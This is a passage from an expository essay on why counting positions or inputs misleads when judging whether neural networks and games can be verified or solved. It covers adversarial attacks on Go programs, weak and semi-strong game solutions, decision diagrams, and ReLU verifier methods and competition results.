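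The small number of positions made it possible to find all of these failures, but it didn't make the networks any better. It also meant that the checker didn't have to list complete games. If every move brings checkmate closer, the network must win from every position, so checking each position once covers all possible games. Claude Opus 5 built networks that meet this standard. They store the distance to checkmate for every position and force checkmate within the sixteen- and ten-move limits.

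An exhaustive check can still miss an error if the oracle makes the same mistake as the network. In a separate attempt at the rook endgame, another instance of Claude Sonnet 5 wrote a network and an oracle that both treated the lone king's capture of an undefended rook as illegal. Checking whether the network's moves were legal in every position did not reveal the error. That instance noticed it only when it played out complete games.

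#### Nim and Wythoff's game

The network for Nim needs no stored exceptions, because it calculates the right move. Write the size of each pile in binary and line up the digits. The player to move is losing if every column contains an even number of 1s. The network can compare two digits a and b with

XOR(a, b) = ReLU(a + b) − 2 × ReLU(a + b − 1),

which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. The same few units do this in every position.

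Wythoff's game has two piles, and a player takes any number of objects from one pile or the same number from both. The losing positions also follow a formula. They are the pairs (⌊nφ⌋, ⌊nφ²⌋) for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, where φ is the golden ratio, about 1.618, and the brackets mean rounding down. The first four are (0, 0), (1, 2), (3, 5) and (4, 7). For piles of up to seven objects, Claude Sonnet 5 built a network that relies on a stored table of 57 of the 64 positions.

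The effect on size is clearest when the same model builds networks for two games with similar numbers of positions. Claude Opus 5's network for Nim, with 512 positions, needed 3,843 parameters, while its network for Wythoff's game, with 441 positions, needed 32,340.

Garrido Merchán argues that the table for Wythoff's game must grow with the piles, because φ is irrational and no circuit of fixed size can calculate the rounded multiples for every n. For any fixed limit on the piles, however, an approximation to φ is enough. If a and b are the smaller and larger piles and neither exceeds seven, the position is losing exactly when

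0 ≤ 1.618 × (b − a) − a < 1.

A few ReLUs can test this for the result of each move. The game therefore does not require a table, and the language models chose to build the network with one. A more compact design would not help a black-box checker in either game, because the checker would still have to try every position.

### Go, where nobody can visit every position

Go has about 2 × 10^170 legal positions on the full board, so nobody can check a Go network at all of them. Nobody has an oracle for the full board either. Exact solutions are still limited to small boards, such as the 5 × 6 and 4 × 7 boards in *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (2026). Developers instead judge their programs by game results, and by that standard the best have been superhuman for years.

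Some serious weaknesses did not show up in those results. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary program trained only to beat KataGo, a leading open-source Go program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. The adversary could win even when KataGo's search made ten million visits to positions before each move. One of the researchers learned the strategy and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

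The adversaries are poor all-round players. Adam Gleave, who worked on the research, told Scientific American that the team had beaten them "fairly easily". The adversaries win by leading a strong program into positions it misjudges. KataGo had learned mostly by playing against itself, and a strong player facing a copy of itself has little reason to enter such positions.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of removing the weakness:

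- KataGo's developer had added examples of the known losing positions to its training. The original adversary stopped winning, but after further training against the improved network it won up to 92 per cent of games.
- The researchers then ran nine rounds in which they trained a defender against the latest adversary and a new adversary against the defender. A fresh adversary beat the final defender in 81 per cent of games, after less than 5 per cent as much computation as the defender's training had used.
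- They also replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. Adversaries beat that too, in 78 per cent of games according to Scientific American.

These results support the black-box argument, because each round of training dealt with losing positions that somebody had found and left similar ones that nobody had tried. But these failures differ from the single planted error described earlier, because most of the successful attacks that Tseng and colleagues found involve one general pattern, a group of stones that forms a ring, which amateurs can learn to handle. The adversaries found these failures after visiting only a tiny fraction of the positions, so a huge count doesn't make errors hard to find, even though it prevents a black-box checker from proving that there are none.

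More recent work has found errors without training an adversary. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) analyses 83 problems about whether a group of stones can survive on the full-size board. An exact solver proved the answers and found positions that a trained network had valued wrongly, perhaps because such patterns were rare in its training.

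The Chinese champion Ke Jie has also described the weakness. In an August 2026 livestream, he said that people can now beat the strongest Go programs with deliberately disorderly moves, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). He attributed such wins to a flaw in the programs, not to superior play. His remark isn't experimental evidence, but it fits what the researchers found.

### What changes when the checker can look inside

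Dijkstra concluded that a checker could still establish whether the multiplier was correct, but only by using its internal structure. A multiplier can work like long multiplication on paper, with many copies of a small circuit that adds three binary digits. A checker can try all eight possible inputs to that circuit, do the same for the other basic parts, and then prove that parts connected in this way always give the right product. These few checks and the proof replace 2^54 tests. In *On the reliability of programs*, Dijkstra hoped that well-structured software could eventually reduce the number of necessary tests to zero.

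Reading the weights also reveals the error planted in the king-and-rook network, which a black-box checker might need 2^192 runs to find. The planted unit has a weight of +1 wherever the pattern contains a 1 and −1 wherever it contains a 0, so the weights show exactly which input triggers it.

Knuth gives a similar example from route planning. He estimates that there are about 1.6 × 10^24 ways to cross a 10 × 10 grid of roads from corner to corner without visiting any point twice. With Dijkstra's method, a person can find the shortest route by hand in less than half an hour. The method works because a route's length is the sum of the lengths of its roads, so one calculation about a shared stretch of road applies to every route that uses it. If the lengths of different routes were unrelated, a person would have to measure every route to find the shortest.

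A few problems remain out of reach even for checkers that use structure. Knuth describes a proof by Meyer and Stockmeyer about a simple language for statements about whole numbers. They showed that a circuit able to decide whether any given statement of up to 617 symbols is true needs at least 10^125 components. This bound applies to every circuit design, whereas the black-box argument rules out only checking by trial.

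The main hardness result for neural networks is weaker. Vorobyov and Ilyushin cite a proof that checking whether a ReLU network's label stays the same under small changes to its input is NP-complete, which places the problem in a large family for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. But the result applies to the hardest networks of a given size, and a particular network may be much easier to check.

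## The view that the count misleads, with evidence from solved games

Game researchers have found shortcuts like those Dijkstra proposed for the multiplier. Heule and Rothkrantz argue that the number of positions doesn't determine whether people can solve a game, because a good method may need to deal with only a few of them. They compare games by solution size, the number of positions for which a solver must store a move or a strategy. Qubic, which is tic-tac-toe on a 4 × 4 × 4 cube, has about 10^30 positions, but the first solution, in 1980, stored only 2,929. Awari, a game of sowing seeds around a ring of pits, has only about 10^12 positions, but nobody solved it until the early 2000s, and the solution stored nearly 90 per cent of them.

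Qubic is easy to solve because a player can win with a chain of threats. Three in a line is a threat the opponent has to block, so a solver can ignore every other reply. The cube also has 192 symmetries, which reduce the 249,984 ways of playing the first three moves to seven. Awari has only one symmetry, and its solvers had to work through the positions by brute force.

Heule and Rothkrantz still use the count for games where no shortcut applies. They expect such a game to be solvable only if it has no more than about 10^10 positions or 10^20 lines of play. Irving's solution of pentago has since shown that their limit on positions was too low.

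### One good reply is enough

A weak solution needs only one good reply to each opposing move. Suppose a game lasts four moves and offers three choices at each, giving 3^4 = 81 ways to play it. To prove that the first player can at least draw, a solver picks one move for the first player at each turn and follows all three replies, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 lines of play. To prove that the first player can't do better, the solver picks one move at each of the second player's turns and follows all three of the first player's options, which gives another 9. The line in which both players make their chosen moves belongs to both groups, so 17 lines are enough to prove that the game is a draw.

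A game with b choices at each of d moves has b^d lines of play. Each player's half of the proof needs about b^(d/2) of them, the square root of the total. In a game of 40 moves with three choices each, the whole proof needs about 7 billion of the 1.2 × 10^19 lines.

Programs usually look for such proofs with alpha-beta search, which abandons a move as soon as one reply shows it is no better than a move already examined. The search reaches the square root only if it tries the best move first every time, and the best moves aren't known in advance. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007), in *Checkers Is Solved*, sent about 15 million positions to their search programs and later found that 3.3 million would have been enough.

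They solved checkers (English draughts) by working from both ends of the game. Retrograde analysis gave them the value of every position with ten or fewer pieces, and a forward search followed play from the opening until it reached one of those positions. The forward search covered about 10^14 positions, and they had to analyse only 19 of the roughly 300 ways to play the first three moves. Neither method would have been practical alone. They estimated that a database of every position would fill 10^18 bytes even with excellent compression, and that a perfectly ordered alpha-beta search from the start would visit about 10^21 positions.

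Considine (2024), in *Compressed Game Solving*, lists three weak solutions that cover a tiny part of the state space:

| Game | Year solved | State space | Positions solved | Share of the state space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 2007 | 5 × 10^20 | 3.9 × 10^13 | 1 in 13 million |
| Fanorona | 2008 | 10^21 | 6.3 × 10^9 | 1 in 160 billion |
| Othello | 2023 | 10^28 | 1.5 × 10^9 | 1 in 7 × 10^18 |

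These figures leave out much of the computation. The checkers figure covers only the endgame database. The Othello figure counts positions with 36 empty squares, and solving each one required searching about a billion more positions. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, puts the whole search at about 1.5 × 10^18 positions, or one for every 7 billion in the game. At the speed of the pentago computation, that search would take about twelve weeks, while visiting all 10^28 positions would take 1.5 billion years.

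Takizawa used estimated results to decide where to search. Othello has 2,958,551 positions with 50 empty squares, after merging symmetrical ones and leaving out those with no legal move. An existing Othello program spent ten seconds estimating the score of each. Takizawa then picked 2,587 positions whose estimated results, if correct, would make the whole game a draw, and proved those results. A wrong estimate would have wasted computing time but could not have made the final proof wrong.

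### Two forecasts about Othello

In 2021, Galassi expected even a weak solution of Tablut to be difficult because Othello and other games with similar numbers of positions were unsolved. Takizawa solved Othello two years later, although it has about seven times as many positions as the upper bound for Tablut. Tablut may still be difficult to solve, but its number of positions is no longer a good reason to expect that.

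Schaeffer and colleagues made a better forecast in 2007, when they named Othello as the next popular game that researchers were likely to solve, although it has about 20 million times as many positions as checkers. It helps that every move in Othello fills a square, so positions can't repeat during a game, whereas pieces in Tablut can move back and forth.

A count can also make a game look easier to solve than it is. A 6 × 6 Go board has at most 3^36 arrangements, or about 1.5 × 10^17, thousands of times fewer than the number of positions in checkers. But the largest boards that *Solving Go under Positional Superko* lists as solved have about 30 points. Positional superko forbids recreating any earlier board, so the legal moves depend on the history of the game, and one arrangement of stones can stand for many different positions.

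### What a weak solution leaves out

A weak solution saves work by leaving some positions unsolved. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that if one side makes a losing mistake, their proof may not show how to win. Takizawa's Othello program doesn't always take advantage of a mistake either.

*Semi-Strongly Solved* (Takizawa, 2024) defines a level between weakly and strongly solved. A semi-strong solution gives the exact value of every position that can arise when one player always makes the program's chosen best move and the other makes any legal move, whichever player the program controls. The program can therefore exploit every mistake its opponent makes. The solution does not cover positions that the program's own play would have avoided.

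Takizawa compared the three levels on the standard Connect Four board:

| Kind of solution | Positions |
|---|---|
| Weak | 96,450,672 |
| Semi-strong | 499,443,974 |
| Strong | 4,531,985,219,092 |

The semi-strong solution covers every possible opponent with about 9,000 times fewer positions than the strong one. But Takizawa used an existing strong solution to put the best moves first, so the two smaller figures measure how large a proof has to be, not how much work it takes to find. On a 6 × 6 Othello board, where Takizawa had no strong solution, the weak search visited 1.3 billion positions and the semi-strong one 43 billion. An attempt to list every reachable position ran out of storage after 4.5 trillion, with the board only partly filled.

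A weak solution is small because the solver chooses the moves for one side. A network that plays a game also makes only one move in each position, so its checker can skip the positions that those moves never lead to. An image network doesn't choose which pictures it is given, so its checker has to cover every possible picture, just as a weak solution has to cover every opposing move. The checker therefore can't skip pictures the way a weak solution skips positions.

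### Storing a set without listing it

A binary decision diagram can describe a huge set without listing its members. It is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions that ends in "in the set" or "not in the set". Two routes share the rest of the chart when they leave the same questions to ask.

Four switches have 16 possible settings, and an odd number of switches are on in eight of them. This set of eight can be represented by a diagram in which each node tests one switch, taking the switches in order. After each test, all that matters is whether the number of switches on so far is even or odd, so the diagram needs one node for the first switch and two for each of the others, seven in all. For 100 switches, the diagram needs 199 nodes, while the set has 2^99 members, about 6 × 10^29.

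A computer can combine two diagrams without unpacking them, for example to find the settings that belong to both sets. The work depends on the number of nodes, not the number of members, so a program can run retrograde analysis on whole sets of positions. It builds one diagram for all the positions that can arise after each number of moves, then works backwards from the full board, dividing each set into won, drawn and lost positions.

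Böck solved Connect Four this way in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware* (2025). A diagram of 59,853,336 nodes held all 4.5 × 10^12 positions, about 76,000 for each node. The full solution took 47 hours on a single processor core with 128 gigabytes of memory and filled 89.6 gigabytes on disk. Other researchers estimated in 2014 that their method would need 93 days and a machine with 192 gigabytes.

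The solution compressed much less than the set of positions did. At two bits per position, an ordinary table would fill about 1.1 terabytes, only 13 times the size of Böck's files. One likely reason is that a few simple rules determine which boards can occur, while the winner can depend on the arrangement of the whole board. The speed works out at 27 million positions a second, compared with about 2 million for each thread of the pentago computation. This is a useful gain, but a strong solution would already have seemed feasible from the count alone.

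Böck's files could also provide the missing oracle for the standard Connect Four network. Garrido Merchán says that board has not been solved in any of the three senses, but Böck's table gives the correct value of every position on it. About 342 million positions can arise when one side sticks to the moves in Takizawa's semi-strong solution. If a similar number can arise when the network plays one side, checking them all at the speed of the small-board check would take about four days, compared with about 140 years for all 4.5 × 10^12 positions.

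### Breakthrough on a laptop

Considine used a similar structure, a finite automaton, which can branch more than two ways at each step. It reads a board square by square, and its current state records everything about the squares read so far that still matters. To move a pawn, the program selects the positions where the move is legal and relabels the branches for the squares that change, which makes the move in all of those positions at once.

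Considine applied the method to Breakthrough, a game in which pawns advance and capture diagonally and the first player to reach the far side wins. The set of n positions that could arise in play needed roughly n^0.45 states, slightly fewer than the square root of n. For the sets that matter for solving the game, the exponent was about 0.5 to 0.7.

On a 6 × 6 board, Considine's 2016 laptop computed the values of more than 7 × 10^15 positions, over twice as many as pentago has. The solution was unfinished when Considine submitted the paper, but the stage with the most positions was complete. The files averaged 49,000 positions per byte, compared with 154 for the checkers database. In one case, 9.5 × 10^13 lost positions fitted into 640,000 states, or about eight megabytes.

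The power that relates the number of states a program needs to the number of positions can matter more than the position count itself. Considine's program uses 12 bytes per state. Tablut has at most 1.4 × 10^27 positions. If the program needed that number raised to the 0.45 power, the states would fit into about 20 terabytes, but at the 0.7 power they would take 120 million terabytes. Nobody appears to have measured which power is closer for Tablut, so we can't tell from the upper bound alone whether this method could solve the game.

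### Regularity and encoding

These savings depend on regularity, and most sets have none. N positions can be labelled won, drawn or lost in 3^N ways, but k bits of storage can distinguish only 2^k of them. Any method must therefore use about 1.6 bits per position for most labellings, which is hardly better than a table. For this reason, Considine expects compression only for "interesting sets of positions", such as those that one player can win within 20 moves.

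Real games differ in how regular they are. Considine found smaller savings for chess and for Amazons, in which queens shoot arrows that block squares, although storage still seemed to grow more slowly than the number of positions. There is also no proof that the running time scales with the compressed size. Combining two automata can take time proportional to the product of their sizes, and Considine relies on the observation that it usually takes much less.

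The way a program describes the set matters too. *Symbolic Parity Game Solvers that Yield Winning Strategies* (2020) notes that decision diagrams can be extremely efficient, but only with a suitable encoding and order of tests. For example, a diagram that checks whether two rows of 20 switches match needs 60 nodes if it tests the first switch in each row, then the second in each, and so on. It needs more than 3 million if it tests the whole of one row before starting the other, because it then needs a separate path for every combination of settings in the first row.

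Connect Four shows the same effect. A natural encoding uses two yes-or-no variables for each square, one for each player's discs, and one more for whose turn it is, for a total of 85. Edelkamp and Kissmann proved that with this encoding, the work of counting the positions grows exponentially with the shorter side of the board, whatever the order of the variables. Böck's encoding needs only 50 variables. In each column, the highest 1 marks the lowest empty square, and the digits below it show who owns each disc. For example, a column with the first player's disc at the bottom and the second player's on top of it is 1010000, read upwards. This encoding let Böck solve the game in 128 gigabytes of memory, which was not enough for the older one. However, Böck's encoding works badly on boards with many rows.

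Wythoff's game, for which Claude Sonnet 5 wrote a network with a large table, also becomes simple in the right notation. Its losing positions follow no short pattern in binary. But people can write whole numbers as sums of the Fibonacci numbers 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, without using two neighbours. In this notation, 4 is 101 (3 + 1) and 7 is 1010 (5 + 2). A position is losing exactly when the smaller pile's digits end in an even number of 0s, or none, and the larger pile has the same digits with one more 0 at the end. A small automaton can check this for piles of any size. Liang (2026) recounts in *A Finite Automaton Approach to Combinatorial Games* that Fraenkel found the link between the losing positions and Fibonacci notation.

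### Circuits with more than 10^20 states

Engineers used decision diagrams to check circuits long before Böck applied them to Connect Four. The state of a circuit is the contents of all its memory cells, so each one-bit cell doubles the number of possible states. A circuit with 67 one-bit cells has more than 10^20 possible states. A designer might need to know whether the circuit can ever reach a state in which two components send signals along the same wire.

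Earlier checking programs kept a list or table that grew in proportion to the number of states. Burch, Clarke and colleagues (1992), in *Symbolic Model Checking*, replaced the table with decision diagrams, which Bryant had introduced in 1986. In the simplest kind of check, a program starts with a diagram of a circuit's initial states and repeatedly adds every state that can follow in one step, until there are no new ones to add. If the final diagram contains no forbidden state, the circuit can never reach one.

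"Symbolic Model Checking: 10^20 States and Beyond" described a way to check systems with more than 10^20 states, and later refinements took such checks past 10^120 states, far more than any computer could visit individually. But the growing number of states is still a major obstacle in large industrial designs, and engineers often have to simplify the model before they can check it.

This is closer to verifying a network than a weak solution is, because it covers every reachable state and the checker doesn't choose the circuit's inputs. It also requires seeing how the circuit works, so a black-box checker couldn't use it.

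### Games with infinitely many positions

In some games, a short proof covers infinitely many positions. In the earlier game of taking one or two counters from a pile, the losing piles appear to be the multiples of three. From a multiple of three, no move leaves another multiple of three. From any other pile, the player can take one or two counters to leave a multiple of three. These two facts prove the rule for piles of every size, including those too large to list in any table.

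Liang automated this kind of argument. The program first generates a candidate finite automaton that sorts positions into won and lost. It then checks that no move leads from one lost position to another, and that every won position has a move to a lost one. Automata can represent the set of positions that a move leads to, so the program can check both conditions for positions of every length.

Liang's main examples are octal games, in which players take counters from heaps and may sometimes split a heap in two. Liang writes a position as a string, with o for a counter and x for a boundary between heaps, so heaps of one and two counters become xoxoox. A move replaces a short piece of the string. In the versions Liang studied, the two players have different legal moves. The program solved most of the games with the simplest rules, but some have patterns it can't yet handle.

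Nim is the extreme case, because the number of positions is almost no guide to how hard the game is to solve. With m piles of up to n objects, there are (n + 1)^m positions, but the number of states in Considine's automaton is only proportional to m × n. Twenty piles of up to 99 objects have 10^40 positions, far more than the upper bound for Tablut, yet an automaton with a few thousand states can identify the losing ones. The formula built into Garrido Merchán's Nim network goes further, because the formula itself works for any number of piles of any size.

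### Why larger boards stay hard

Shortcuts like these probably don't exist for every game. To study how difficulty grows, computer scientists generalise a game to boards of any size and ask how quickly a program could find the winner from any given position. In *Sowing the Seeds of Intractability*, Dickey and Mader (2026) proved that this problem is PSPACE-complete for Kalah, in which players pick up the stones in one of their pits and drop them one by one into the pits that follow. If a program could solve it in time that grew only as a fixed power of the board's size, similarly fast programs could solve every problem that needs only a moderate amount of memory. Most computer scientists think this is impossible.

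The proof turns a logic puzzle into a Kalah position. In the puzzle, Alice and Bob take turns deciding whether statements are true or false, and Alice wants a formula to come out true. When Alice chooses in the Kalah version, two of Bob's piles threaten her stones, and she has time to capture only one. Her capture stands for "true" or "false", depending on the pile. When Bob chooses, he destroys one of the piles that Alice could have used for a capture. At the end, Bob picks one part of the formula, and Alice can stop his last threat only if their choices have made that part true. Alice can therefore force a win in Kalah exactly when she can force one in the puzzle.

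Dickey and Mader list similar results for other games. Hex and Othello are also PSPACE-complete. Chess, checkers and Go under Japanese rules are EXPTIME-complete, so no fast general method can exist for them.

None of these results settles whether a computer can solve one particular board. Researchers have solved Kalah with six pits a side and up to six stones in each. The new proof doesn't contradict this, because its hard positions need ever wider boards and carefully arranged stones. Dickey and Mader show that for any fixed number of pits, the work grows only as a power of the number of stones. Checkers is in the harder of the two groups, but Schaeffer and colleagues weakly solved the standard board. Similarly, the NP-completeness result for ReLU networks doesn't settle whether a computer can check one particular network.

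A large count doesn't prove that a game is hard. In a simplified version of Kalah, the number of positions that can follow from one starting position may grow exponentially. Dickey and Mader point out that such growth would make listing every position impractical, but wouldn't rule out a fast way to find the winner.

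## How verifiers check infinitely many network inputs at once

Verifiers work with whole sets of inputs, much as some game solvers use decision diagrams to work with whole sets of positions. They read the network's weights, so the black-box argument does not apply to them. Most of them combine interval bounds, linear relaxation, and branch and bound. A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is enough to show how these methods work:

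y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Suppose x₁ and x₂ can each be any number from 0 to 1, and the goal is to prove that y is never less than −0.5.

### Interval bounds

The method that needs the least computation tracks the lowest and highest value that each number in the network could take. It starts from the ranges of the inputs and moves forward one layer at a time. To find the lowest possible value of a weighted sum, it takes the low end of every input with a positive weight and the high end of every input with a negative weight. The opposite choice gives the highest value.

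In the example, x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, and x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1. The ReLUs leave the range of x₁ + x₂ unchanged and cut the range of x₁ − x₂ to between 0 and 1. The lower bound on y is therefore 0 − 1 = −1. Since −1 is less than −0.5, the method can't prove the property. It hasn't disproved it either, because y may never reach −1.

In fact, y never does, because x₁ + x₂ is 0 only when both inputs are 0, while x₁ − x₂ is 1 only when x₁ is 1. The interval method combines these two extremes because it ignores that both units read the same inputs.

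Errors like this can build up from layer to layer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin bounded the outputs of several digit-recognition networks twice, first with a more precise method and then with intervals replacing some of the intermediate bounds. The two results were almost identical for a network with two layers of 256 units, but differed by up to 5.6 with four layers and up to 792 with six.

### Linear relaxation

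A verifier can avoid much of this error by storing a formula for each unit instead of a range. Weighted sums cause no difficulty, because a sum of linear formulas is also linear. A ReLU does cause difficulty if its input z could be either negative or positive, since its graph then has a bend. The verifier encloses the bent graph between two straight lines. If z lies between l and u, with l below 0 and u above it, then

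λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l),

where λ can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the graph.

In the example, x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so its ReLU changes nothing. For x₁ − x₂, the range is −1 to 1, and the upper line is (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. Since y subtracts this unit's output, an upper bound on the unit gives a lower bound on y:

y ≥ x₁ + x₂ − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5.

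The right-hand side is smallest when both inputs are 0, where it equals −0.5. That is just enough to prove the property for every input in the square.

The bound is still loose, because the true minimum of y is 0. This relaxation could not prove that y ≥ −0.1, for example, even though it is true. CROWN, a widely used form of linear relaxation, works backwards from the output to express the bounds in terms of the original inputs. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts λ separately for each unit to make the final bound as tight as possible. Both methods can fail to prove a true property, but they cannot prove a false one unless there is a software bug or rounding error.

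### Branch and bound

A ReLU's graph consists of two straight pieces, so a verifier can remove the looseness by treating them as separate cases. If x₁ is at least x₂, the unit that computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is on, and

y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂.

If x₁ is less than x₂, that unit is off and y = x₁ + x₂. Neither expression for y can be negative when the inputs are between 0 and 1, so these two cases prove that y ≥ 0 for infinitely many inputs, and no higher lower bound is true.

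In larger networks, splitting every unit would create far too many cases, so verifiers split only where they need to. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, set out the usual procedure, called branch and bound. For an image network, it goes roughly as follows:

1. Use a relaxation to calculate a lower bound on the margin, which is how far the correct label's score lies above the best wrong one.
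2. If the bound is positive, the label is right for every input in this subproblem, so discard it.
3. Otherwise, choose a ReLU that could be on or off and create two subproblems, one for each state.
4. Repeat until no subproblems remain, which proves the property.

If every ReLU in a subproblem has a fixed state and an exact calculation still gives a negative margin, the verifier has found a counterexample. Branch and bound can therefore always reach an answer, given enough time. The verifier can split the inputs instead of the units, for example into x₁ ≤ 0.5 and x₁ > 0.5, which works well for networks with few inputs.

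The number of subproblems can grow exponentially with the number of splits, so much recent work tries to reduce that number. Ren and colleagues found that the bound on the margin usually rises with each split. On four of the five image networks they examined, more than 97 per cent of the paths through the search had no split that lowered the bound. Their program therefore fixes several units at once and backtracks if it has fixed more than necessary. Across 500 queries, this reduced the average time by 17 to 30 per cent, depending on the network.

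Another approach uses each split to narrow the set of inputs. In the example, assuming that x₁ is less than x₂ rules out half of the square of inputs, and a smaller set can give tighter bounds on all the other units. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) presents a fast way to do this, which reduced the number of subproblems by up to 96 per cent.

### Counting activation patterns

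An activation pattern records whether each ReLU is on or off for a given input. The network applies the same linear formula to all inputs with the same pattern, so a verifier can find the lowest output among them without trying each one. Patterns are therefore a more natural unit to count than inputs when the verifier can read the weights.

A network with n ReLUs has at most 2^n patterns, since each unit has two states. Just as the 3^9 ways to fill a tic-tac-toe board include positions that no game reaches, this bound can include patterns that no input produces. In the example, two units could have four patterns, but only two occur because x₁ + x₂ is never negative in the square, so its unit is always on.

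For a single layer of 100 units on two inputs, the crude bound is 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30. To get a better one, picture the inputs as points on a plane. Each unit switches on or off along a straight line, so every pattern corresponds to one of the regions between the lines. The first line divides the plane into two regions. Each new line crosses each earlier line at most once, so the kth line passes through at most k regions and adds at most k new ones. With 100 lines, there are at most

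1 + (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5,051 regions,

and therefore at most 5,051 patterns.

With d inputs, the number of patterns for one layer of n units is at most the number of ways to choose d or fewer of the units. In a deeper network, each later layer can divide every existing region again, so the bounds for the layers multiply:

| Network | Crude bound, 2^n | Better bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 units in one layer, 2 inputs | 1.3 × 10^30 | 5,051 |
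| 100 units in one layer, 5 inputs | 1.3 × 10^30 | 79,375,496 |
| 100 units in one layer, 100 inputs | 1.3 × 10^30 | 1.3 × 10^30 |
| 300 units in six layers of 50, 5 inputs | 2.0 × 10^90 | 1.8 × 10^38 |

Galassi similarly tightened the bound for Tablut by leaving out impossible boards. The rules of Tablut alone determine which boards are possible, but a network's possible patterns depend on its weights, so two networks of the same shape can have very different numbers of possible patterns.

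Even the better bound can greatly exceed the work a verifier has to do. A subproblem that fixes the states of ten out of 100 units covers every pattern with those ten states, up to 2^90 of them. For the five image networks that Ren and colleagues examined, the reported search trees had between 163 and 2,535 subproblems. The number of patterns, like the number of positions in a game, can therefore be a misleading measure of the work required.

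### Networks for avoiding aircraft collisions

ACAS Xu advises uncrewed aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Engineers developed a set of neural networks for it as a compact replacement for a large lookup table of scores. A table with only 50 values for each of five inputs would have 50^5 rows, or about 310 million, whereas each ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters. But a network also accepts the values between a table's rows, so checking it row by row would leave infinitely many inputs untested.

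There are 45 of these networks. Each has five inputs that describe the aircraft's situation, 300 ReLUs in six layers, and five outputs that score the possible advisories. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. Researchers have written ten properties for the networks to satisfy. One forbids the advisory "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* how current verifiers handle these networks. Each query consists of one network, one property and a time limit. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, which makes 186 queries. Researchers' first attempts at these queries took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2025 the limit was 116 seconds per query, and three verifiers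 settled all 186. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47. One of the three, nnenum, proved several properties in less than two seconds without a graphics processor.

If a computer stores each of the five inputs as a 32-bit number, there are up to 2^160 combinations, or about 1.5 × 10^48. That is more than the 10^47 positions of chess, yet each query took less than two minutes. This still achieves much less than strongly solving chess would, because each property covers only some of the situations the aircraft could meet and requires far less of the network than giving the best advisory in each.

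### What current verifiers can settle

The ACAS Xu queries are part of VNN-COMP, an annual competition in which the organisers run every verifier on rented machines of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns ten points, and a wrong answer loses 150. α,β-CROWN won the main track in 2025. It settled 2,575 of 2,699 queries, or 95 per cent, proving 1,493 properties and refuting 1,082.

All 124 queries that it left open were about image networks. The overall share also depends heavily on one group of 1,080 queries about sentence classifiers with only 4,000 parameters each. Without that group, the share falls to 92 per cent. The results for individual groups, including two from a separate track, vary much more:

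| Networks | Inputs | Parameters | Queries settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 30 | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| CIFAR-100 image networks | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 129 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet image network | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 175 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 125 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image network | 150,528 | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

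VGG-16, the largest network in the table, has about two thousand times as many parameters as the vision transformers, but α,β-CROWN settled all of its queries. This is partly because of how the queries were chosen. Some of the VGG-16 queries let only one pixel vary, while the transformer queries leave out pictures that a simple relaxation could verify and those for which a standard attack found a counterexample. We therefore can't infer from the percentages how many of a network's possible inputs anyone has checked, or how often a verifier would succeed on randomly chosen pictures.

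The 2026 competition was larger. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main track had 3,373 queries about 467 networks, ranging from about 100 parameters to 138 million, with time limits averaging about 140 seconds per query. α,β-CROWN won again, ahead of Vibecheck, a verifier that a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

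The largest of these networks is about a seventh the size of a language model with a billion parameters. Memory is one obstacle to verifying larger networks, because verifiers usually keep both the weights and the coefficients of their linear bounds on one graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin bounded a network whose main layer took 4 gigabytes to store, and the calculation needed about 27 gigabytes. Dividing the calculation between two processors halved the memory needed on each. For deeper networks, however, this way of dividing the work relied on interval bounds, which caused the errors of up to 792 described above.

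Verifiers can also make mistakes. For the 2025 competition, the α,β-CROWN team designed 50 queries and hid a counterexample in each. α,β-CROWN found all 50. NeuralSAT, which came second overall, wrongly reported 12 of the 50 properties as proved, and another verifier, CORA, wrongly reported 18. Trusting a verifier's proof therefore requires trusting the program that produced it, much as an exhaustive check of a game depends on its oracle.

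### Why no known method is fast on every network

The proof that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and solving it means making each variable true or false so that every clause is true.

Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The clause "a or b or not c" fails only when a and b are 0 and c is 1, so

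ReLU(c − a − b)

is 1 when it fails and 0 when it is true. A network can have one such unit for each clause. Let its first output, y₁, be 1 minus the sum of all these units. Then y₁ is 1 if every clause is true and 0 or less if any clause fails.

The inputs could also be fractions, which have no meaning in the puzzle. The network therefore needs another output to detect them. For x between 0 and 1,

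ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1)

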